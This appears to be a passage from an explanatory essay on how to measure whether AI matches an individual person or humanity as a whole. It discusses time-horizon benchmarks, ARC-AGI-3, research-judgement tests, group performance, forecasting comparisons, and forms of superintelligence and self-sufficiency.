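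The objection is fair against anyone who calls such a standard "human-level". But broad ability is still worth measuring, because machines acquire it in a way that people cannot. Yampolskiy observes that we cannot easily transfer skills between people to create someone with the abilities of all humans, whereas a developer can in principle put many skills into one system. In 2020 he suggested that such a system would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. That average gives no extra weight to the problems people care about, so a machine could score higher largely because of tasks that no human has ever wanted done.

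## Expertise that takes months or years to build

People build expertise in a field largely by spending time on it, but most of the tests described so far take a person only minutes or hours. A machine could pass all of them and still be unable to do the parts of one person's work that take much longer.

### From one second to one year

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed measuring AI systems against people who have limited time. He defined a *t-AGI* as a system that does better than most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

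| Time *t* | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object, answering a trivia question, telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
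| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the human, so the machine can run for as long as necessary and in any number of copies. Ngo expects that a system able to do a task will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. He also extends the definition to groups of people, which matters for the goal of matching humanity as a whole.

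A 1-year AGI differs slightly from the individual target. It has to beat experts in most fields, which no single person can do. But because it only has to do this in most fields, it could still fail at many cognitive tasks, including some that every adult can do.

Ngo expects longer tasks to be harder for machines because even humans struggle to act coherently over long periods. The longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training data. Each long training example also takes more time and computing power, so developers can collect fewer of them.

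The scale stops at one year because Ngo thinks people can nearly always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. His argument is more convincing for carrying out a plan than for finding one. Andrew Wiles worked on the proof for about seven years, and he could not have handed out the parts at the start because he did not yet know what they were.

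### Measuring time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar to *t* for a narrower range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

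*P* = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*H*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *d* is the time a human needs and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50 per cent horizon, because *P* is one half when *d* equals *H*. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which *P* is 0.8. Neither horizon says how long the AI itself works, and it is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

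*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row comes from a newer set of tasks.

| Model | Release | Length of task for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
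| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The newer tasks come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure for Astra, presumably at 50 per cent success, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Horizons at 80 per cent are much shorter. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. For the newest models, he uses extrapolations from a general index of AI ability that come to roughly six to nine hours.

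The difference between the two horizons matters to anyone who relies on the work. If a model's 50 per cent horizon is 20 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours, the same curve gives about 94 minutes at 90 per cent and less than 6 minutes at 99 per cent. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A wide gap also shows that length is only part of what makes a task hard, because if only length mattered, an agent would succeed at nearly everything below some duration and fail at nearly everything above it. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

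### From software tests to a working day

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a program can check the results. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are contrived. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes, for example, and none involves working with or against another agent.

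The estimates are least certain for long tasks. In METR's January 2026 version of the test, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest. Its 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

Doubling the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

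Results from real workplaces are lower. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. Two points are too few for a reliable fit, but Naam's more detailed analysis gives a similar 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about nine minutes.

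Part of the discrepancy comes from which humans the AI is compared with. METR's professionals are new to each problem, so they resemble freelancers or new hires. An OpenAI researcher already knows the code and remembers last week's failed experiment, and may finish in twenty minutes what would take a newcomer hours. A machine can therefore match the newcomer long before it matches the experienced colleague. Epoch AI, a research group, had six models do tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for an employee.

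### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo also predicted, with more than 50 per cent confidence, that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones. This was mostly right. By late 2025 Anthropic had reported that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), though distributing an app is a further step.

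He wrongly predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes. Ten months after his deadline, agents at OpenAI still failed about a fifth of tasks not much longer than ten minutes. His prediction that AI would write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books also looks wrong, although "publishable" is a loose standard. In *AI #196*, from November 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing, though he also quoted Dan Hendrycks praising the prose of a new Google model.

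Ngo correctly expected the best humans to remain better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon METR had measured at the turn of the year was about five hours. Claude's 30-hour project does not contradict this, because a horizon depends on how often an agent succeeds across many tasks, and the app was a single success. Ngo also expected humans to stay ahead at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. That held for 2025, but Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months later.

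Ngo underestimated the speed of progress, at least for software. In the replies to his post, he guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, which meant AI would take six or seven years to work coherently for several days. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons grow tenfold in about a year, and they reached a work week little more than three years after his post.

### What the expert learned before the clock started

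Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, replied to Ngo that a short answer can depend on years of learning. The physicist Edward Witten has spent decades building his own intuitions about string theory, so he could give one-second answers to many questions in the field that no AI of 2023 could answer at all. Byrnes suggested that a fair comparison would use a person who starts the task knowing only what appears repeatedly on the internet.

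He also gave an example from his own work, when he helped with the early design of a new type of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. Over a month or two, he developed a set of concepts for thinking about that particular device. If a colleague then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the effects on performance and some ways to compensate, even if nobody had raised the question before. That ability took weeks to build, and nothing closely similar was available online.

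Ngo replied that his framework already covers this. A month of original lidar research is a task for a 1-month AGI. Testing an AI on the particular questions that one engineer has been studying is an unfair comparison because those questions favor her. GPT-4 could probably answer many questions about lidar in general that she couldn't.

Byrnes answered that Witten could choose the question himself, by posing one about string theory that no AI could answer and then answering it. Ngo said that an AI could likewise pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, since a person might answer if given more time, whereas if GPT-4 can't answer a question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years either. Ngo replied that his framework is meant precisely to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited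 time.

Ngo's answer works if *t* includes the time a person spends learning for the task. But *t* then depends on when the timing starts. Witten's quick judgement is a one-second task if timed from the question, and the work of decades if timed from the start of his education.

Another reply to Ngo's post pointed out that some learning takes longer than a year, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch. Ngo's reason for stopping at a year does not apply here, because ten students cannot each do a tenth of a surgeon's training. The later stages build on the earlier ones, and one person needs the complete skill. The same reply described a hypothetical AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one for which no training data existed. People would then still have a place in the economy as new kinds of work appeared.

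People can learn unfamiliar work, so a system that matches one human must be able to do so too. An adult who has never worked with lidar can become useful at it in a few months. A system that already knows all about lidar can match her at that job and still be unable to learn the next unfamiliar one as she could.

### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet treats that ability as intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is

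difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge of chess. One plays well after fifty games, and the other needs fifty million to reach the same level. They end up equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's ARC tests are designed to measure this. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small game-like environments it has not seen before, without instructions in words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that the system has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and then plan its moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

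By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, which treats all companies' models alike. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models it scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. In November reviews of newer models, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

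The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning between requests. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but the adapted score is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember why they made their last move. The test was almost impossible for AI in March, but by either score it no longer clearly separates the best systems from people.

ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score is not proof of AGI. The number of actions measures how efficiently a system learns during a game, but leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice it absorbed beforehand. Chollet's formula would count that as prior knowledge, so a system could need fewer actions than a person and still be much less efficient by his full definition. The games are also short compared with the two months Byrnes spent on lidar.

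### Learning on the job

Most AI models' weights stay fixed after training, so anything the models learn while working has to fit in the text they are currently reading or in notes they can consult later. A system capable of *continual learning* would keep acquiring knowledge and skills from its work, as an employee does.

Byrnes doubts that notes are a full substitute, because he thinks a model can do things with knowledge stored in its weights that it cannot do with knowledge in the text it is given. He argues that no document, however long, would have turned GPT-2 into GPT-3, its larger successor. In 2023 he concluded that without new algorithms, language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research, but that they might soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person about a month. Ngo disagreed about the book, arguing that an expert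 who spent a month on it would also build up a rich set of ideas, which would make her summary hard to beat.

The GPT-2 example is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 was bad at using any long document. Current models can do much more with what they read. The Riemann proof is also evidence against a firm limit on original work by systems based on language models, though Alpöge guided the approach and a machine can check its own progress in mathematics.

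Evidence on how well AI models learn during use is mixed. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can learn unfamiliar rules within one session. But GPT-5 scored zero in 2025 for storing long-term memories, and in July 2026 Margondai and colleagues found that people were still well ahead of models at learning from few examples. None of these results covers the months of work in one place that usually turn a new hire into an experienced colleague. A model with fixed weights has to make the same progress through its notes, unless its developer retrains it.

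### Research judgement

A researcher also learns which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight new problems in AI research. In every attempt, either the AI being tested or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours in total.

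Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two and an average of three per task, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. The experts had research experience related to their tasks and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best of three people drawn at random from a profession is, on average, at its 75th percentile, so the baseline is probably stronger than a typical expert but weaker than the leaders of the field. A different person can also set the baseline for each task, so it doesn't necessarily represent what any one expert could do across all of them.

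The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This roughly means that it needed 17 hours of computing to reach the score that the best expert reached with 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

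The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the expert have doubled only every 14.6 months. These rates can differ because late improvements take much more computing than early ones, so a small advantage in score can save many hours. Recent models also make better use of long attempts. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 improved its result during the last 10 of the 40 computing hours in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.

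The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was absent from the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. A few days on a well-defined problem may be too short to show whether people are more original.

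Every task also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The 0.54 figure is a lower bound on how the model compares with people, because the experts could see their scores. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it does not test the ability to choose one. METR's November update came closer to testing this by asking models to design new AI evaluations that its staff could use. The staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing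 evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate.

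## What it means to match humanity as a whole

Even a surgeon with twenty years' experience needs an anaesthetist, sterile instruments and a hospital with electricity. Matching humanity as a whole would include doing all the work behind these, but people who use the phrase may mean any of four standards.

| Standard | What the AI must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | Equal the best living person at each task | It diagnoses as well as the best doctor and plays chess as well as the champion |
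| Total output | Produce as much as everyone put together, at ordinary quality | It translates as many pages a day as all the world's translators |
| Organised humanity | Equal what people achieve by working together | It designs an airliner as well as a whole aircraft company |
| Self-sufficiency | Keep an industrial civilisation going without human help | It mines the ore, makes the chips and repairs the power stations |

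An AI that meets the best-person standard matches the composite expert. An AI that meets the organised-humanity standard, written earlier as *m(a)* ≥ *H(a)*, also meets the best-person standard.

Total output is a separate standard from quality. A mediocre translation program running on enough computers could produce more than all living translators combined, yet translate worse than a good translator. A machine better than anyone at everything would fall short on output if it were so expensive that only one copy could run. Self-sufficiency requires less skill than the other standards, since a civilisation can survive without a chess champion, but it also requires physical work.

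### When a group beats its best member

How far *H(a)* exceeds the best individual score depends on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' individual performances combine. The table applies his scheme, as explained in *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012), to a group of four. It also adds compensatory tasks, in which the group averages its members' estimates.

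| Task | How contributions combine | What four people could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The group adds them up | If each can pull 100 kg, they can pull 400 kg |
| Disjunctive | The group chooses one member's proposal | If each has a 50% chance of solving a problem, there is a 94% chance that at least one does |
| Conjunctive | Every member has to succeed | If each climber has a 50% chance of passing an overhang, there is a 6% chance that all do |
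| Compensatory | The group averages them | If their errors are independent and similar in size, the average is typically off by half as much |
| Discretionary | The group decides how to combine them | It depends on what they decide |

On a disjunctive task, the group uses one person's answer, so it can do no better than its best member. Adding people raises the chance that somebody has the answer, but after the first twenty or so, another person makes hardly any difference. On a conjunctive task, where every member must succeed, adding people makes failure more likely.

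The largest gains come from what Steiner called divisible tasks, such as designing an airliner, where members can do different parts. Division of labour also helps with some conjunctive tasks. A climbing party can send its strongest members ahead to fix ropes, so it is no longer limited to what its weakest member could climb unaided.

Real groups often do worse than these figures suggest. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use a formula from 1975:

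actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains

In brainstorming, a well-studied case of loss from working together, groups usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working in separate rooms, mainly because only one person can talk at a time. Groups also overlook correct answers that a member has already found. In a 1954 experiment, three-person US Air Force crews discussed a problem after each member had tried it alone. The crew failed to adopt the correct solution one time in ten when the pilot had found it, but one time in three when the gunner had, because gunners had the lowest status.

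Anyone who compares an AI with organised humanity has to say whether people are organised as they are now or as well as they could be. A real aircraft company loses time to meetings and office politics, so it is easier to match than the best-organised company possible with the same staff.

### Kasparov against fifty thousand people

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young chess stars recommended moves, and the participants argued about them on a forum and chose each move by vote. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected the forum's analysis in one constantly updated file, and the voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any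 other game.

Choosing a move is a disjunctive task, and the crowd went wrong in much the same way as the air crews. Computers have since solved the ending and shown that the position was still a draw after move 50. At move 54, three of the four advisers recommended moves that kept the draw. The fourth, Krush, recommended a losing move, and the voters chose it. The game as a whole was closer to a conjunctive task, since one bad move in about sixty could lose it. A crowd that picks a sound move 99 per cent of the time has only about a 54 per cent chance of playing a game of that length without a mistake.

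The game did not purely pit one mind against many, because Kasparov occasionally consulted two other players and read the crowd's forum, while some of his opponents used chess programs. The crowd also lacked Kasparov, the strongest player alive, whereas humanity as a whole includes him. For most of those 62 moves, humanity's best plan would have been to let him choose.

Later crowds have done about as well or slightly better. In 2024, former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of around 70,000 people (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*). A year later, Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew against a crowd of 143,000 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). In chess, an organised crowd plays at roughly the level of the best individual. By 2020, the best programs were rated nearly 700 points above Carlsen's record rating,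 so they have almost certainly surpassed both the best individuals and organised crowds.

### Forecasters, crowds and machines

Forecasting is a better test of what people gain by combining their judgement. In a forecasting tournament, participants give the probability of an event, such as a cut in interest rates by June, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

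Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 90 and 50 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast, 70 per cent, has a squared error of 0.09. Under this measure, an average forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, but it can score worse than the best of them, as it does here.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares language models with the general public and with *superforecasters*, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores from summer 2024.

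| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |
| General public, median forecast | 0.121 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.096 |

Both human scores come from pooled forecasts, which are usually much better than one person's. Lee and colleagues concluded that the best models had probably passed the average individual by a wide margin, although they had only just caught up with the pooled public. By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped from 2nd place on the leaderboard to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above that median on questions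 taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. Nine of the ten scored higher than every AI, but when Metaculus pooled the forecasts on each side, the humans led by only 1.25 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

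AI has since beaten strong individuals too. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered no more than the next four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts AI level with or ahead of the top humans on standard questions. It is less clear how well AI forecasts events decades ahead or answers conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate.

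People have called the ForecastBench comparison unfair to both sides. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared one model with the median forecast of a crowd, when a fair test would compare one model with one person or many models with many people. This objection matters less now that Cassi's system uses several models to make forecasts and another to examine their reasoning and settle on an answer.

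Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the opposite complaint. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, working largely alone and rarely revising them. They normally discuss questions and update their forecasts as a team, and teams consistently beat individuals in the research Good Judgment cites. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the study's design is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The institute's July result therefore shows that AI matches a pool of experts working separately, which is a weaker benchmark than an organised team.

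Market prices are closer to the work of an organised crowd, because traders see one another's bets and respond. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of them had reliably beaten the market price it was shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

Pooling also improves AI forecasts, up to a point. The best single AI in the Metaculus comparison trailed the pooled professionals by 4.5 points, while pools of two to ten AIs trailed by about 2. Larger pools did worse because each added AI was weaker than the last.

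The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be little better at forecasting than trained humans, especially those working in teams. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they argue that much of the future depends on chance and that people already forecast nearly as well as anyone could. If so, the best person, the best team and the best machine will get similar scores, and matching humanity at forecasting will be only slightly harder than matching one very good forecaster. Designing an airliner is different because one person cannot do it at all. Machines do have an obvious advantage in how many forecasts they can produce. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

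### A year of work by eight billion people

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* extends Ngo's time-limited comparison to groups. A *(t, n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. When *n* is 1, the machine has to beat even the best individual, so this is the best-person standard with a time limit. As *n* grows, the comparison becomes the organised-humanity standard. Ngo says he usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

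Nobody could run that comparison directly, because everyone on Earth would have to spend a year on each task in turn. The eight billion include infants, as well as the farmers and power station workers who keep everyone else alive. People would probably spend most of the year deciding who should do what. The definition makes more sense as a claim about what humanity could achieve if it were already well organised, but no experiment can measure that.

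Researchers could test smaller groups and extrapolate, for instance by giving the same engineering problem to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The trend might not continue, though, because some abilities appear only when a group is large enough to support all the specialists it needs. A company with tens of thousands of employees can build a chip factory, but a hundred people cannot build even a small part of a working one.

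Another test is whether an AI system can solve problems that people have worked on for a very long time. With Alpöge's guidance, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. But only a small part of humanity ever tried, mostly working separately, and Claude had learned from what they published. A single success, picked out afterwards, is also weak evidence of how a system would do on most tasks. A more convincing test would use a list of problems from many fields, fixed in advance, that large organised groups had tried and failed to solve.

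### Faster, more numerous or cleverer

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways of exceeding human abilities. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

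Speed helps most with work that people can't divide among themselves. A mind like Wiles's running 10,000 times faster would need about six hours, instead of seven years, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. It would gain much less on work that has to wait for the outside world. Concrete sets at the same rate however fast the engineer thinks, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years.

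A collective superintelligence, like a human organisation, does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. It is the closest of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence to the organised-humanity standard, but it would have to exceed that standard enormously, because humanity with its present institutions is already a collective intelligence. An AI population that only equalled humanity would meet the standard without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

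Quality of thinking matters for problems that neither faster thinking nor more thinkers would solve. Bostrom compares a difference in quality to the gap between people and other animals. A million chimpanzees would not prove a theorem in a million years, and some ideas may be similarly out of reach for any number of people. A machine that had such ideas would be ahead of organised humanity on those problems, even if its total output fell far short of humanity's.

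Bostrom expected the three forms to lead to one another, because a system with any one of them could eventually develop the technology for the other two. Aguirre also thinks they could occur together. He suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, work with far more information at once, and form larger and more effective groups. He concludes that these systems could replace companies and nations as well as individuals.

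### Many services and no single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could cover the whole range of human abilities without anyone building a single machine that has them all. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. Each would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. Another service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover new kinds of tasks as they appeared.

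Drexler drew part of his case from how engineers already work. They break large problems into parts, build a component for each part and test it separately. AI research also consists of separate tasks, so automating them could speed up AI development without any single agent that improves itself. Drexler argued that people would not need general agents to get very advanced results, though he did not deny that they could build them.

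One objection to dividing the work is that somebody has to decide what the parts are, pass information between them and notice when the original plan was wrong. A single agent that follows a project from beginning to end may do this better, and what it learns in one field can help it in another. The market has also favoured general models since Drexler wrote. Companies now sell one model that translates, writes software and answers medical questions, where he might have expected three services.

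Forecasting gives some support to both sides. The strongest forecasting AIs are specialised systems. Cassi's, for example, has separate stages to break a question into smaller ones, search for news, discard what is irrelevant or out of date, and combine several models' forecasts. But the models inside it are general, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models on their own are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Dividing the work has produced a small lead on a task that takes minutes, whereas Drexler's argument is mostly about much larger projects, where people also have to divide the work.

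If Drexler is right, there may never be a single product that matches humanity. Ten thousand services from hundreds of companies could together do everything people do, even if none of them matched one adult on its own. It would be odd to call that collection one system, since nobody designed it as a whole and its parts might compete. But it could still meet the collective target, which allows for a population of AIs.

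It is hard to know what to count as part of the AI population. If human managers choose the goals, connect the services and correct their mistakes, people are still doing some of the work. Anyone who claims that such a collection matches humanity should specify which jobs humans still do in it. The simplest check is to ask what would happen if those people stopped working.

### Running an industrial civilisation

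The self-sufficiency standard makes that check as strict as possible by removing every human from the economy. Forecasting tournaments and mathematical proofs provide little evidence about whether AI could pass it, because their results are numbers and text. To pass, AI would also have to do physical work, such as repairing the transformers that supply its electricity.

Engineers call this kind of independence *closure*. A 1980 NASA study on automated space missions considered a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. It used the term for the extent to which the factory could supply its own needs, and distinguished closure in materials, in energy and in information. According to the study, more than 90 per cent closure was achievable, with the remainder, such as computer chips, coming from Earth.

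This suggests calling a population of AIs self-sufficient if, with no human help, it could run, repair and replace everything it depends on for as long as the raw materials last. The definition must include the length of time because an automated data centre with enough fuel and spare parts might run for months after its staff left. Replacing the chips when they wear out is far harder, because that takes most of the world's industry.

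Chips are also the item that NASA's designers expected to import. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, which come from thousands of suppliers that have suppliers of their own. The work also includes mining, refining, shipping and maintaining the roads. Few of these jobs require genius, but each depends on others, so sustaining the whole is largely a conjunctive task. If an economy needed 1,000 separate abilities, and AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of having each one independently, it would have a 37 per cent chance of having them all. In practice, an AI population could work around some gaps by stockpiling parts or redesigning products.

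Robots already do a lot of factory work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most repeat a few movements in a place arranged for them, which is very different from finding a leak in an unfamiliar building. Ngo predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better at typical manual work than robots controlled by neural networks, and manufacturers' plans suggest he was right. In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it intended to have humanoid robots sorting parts at a car plant by 2028 and assembling components by 2030, both much simpler jobs than maintaining the plant.

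A self-sufficient AI population would not necessarily match humanity. It could do without farms, hospitals and schools, and would need only enough industry to maintain itself. An economy that also had to keep eight billion people fed and healthy would need many more skills. Conversely, AI could surpass every human organisation at design, planning and research, and so meet the organised-humanity standard for intellectual work, while still depending on people to carry out its plans. If those people left, it would stop running within a few years.

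## Whether many AI copies add up to a civilisation

A developer with one AI system as capable as a person could run a second copy of it, and then a million more. This suggests a short route from the individual target to the collective one:

1. The work a human brain does takes a finite amount of computing.
2. The world has enough computers, or soon will, to do the work of billions of brains.
3. The work of many AI copies adds up.
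4. So enough copies would match humanity.

The argument assumes that a system meeting the individual target already exists, and it leaves out manual work. It fits total output best of the four standards for matching humanity, because it depends on the number of workers and not on how they are organised.

### How much computing a brain needs

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this argument. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain. For ten billion people, the total is 2 × 10²⁶. He projected that $1,000 would buy enough computing to match one human brain in about 2023 and all human brains in about 2049. Dettmers (2015) reports that Kurzweil expected brain-level computing by about 2020 but human-like AI only by 2030, because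 developers need fast computers before they can create the software.

The price of computing has fallen more slowly than the curve requires. Computing per dollar would have to double about every nine months for the same money to go from buying one brain's worth to ten billion brains' worth in 26 years. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, it has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, and at that rate the same increase would take 83 years. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at release. A thousand dollars' worth of it performs about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, less than a three-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for a brain.

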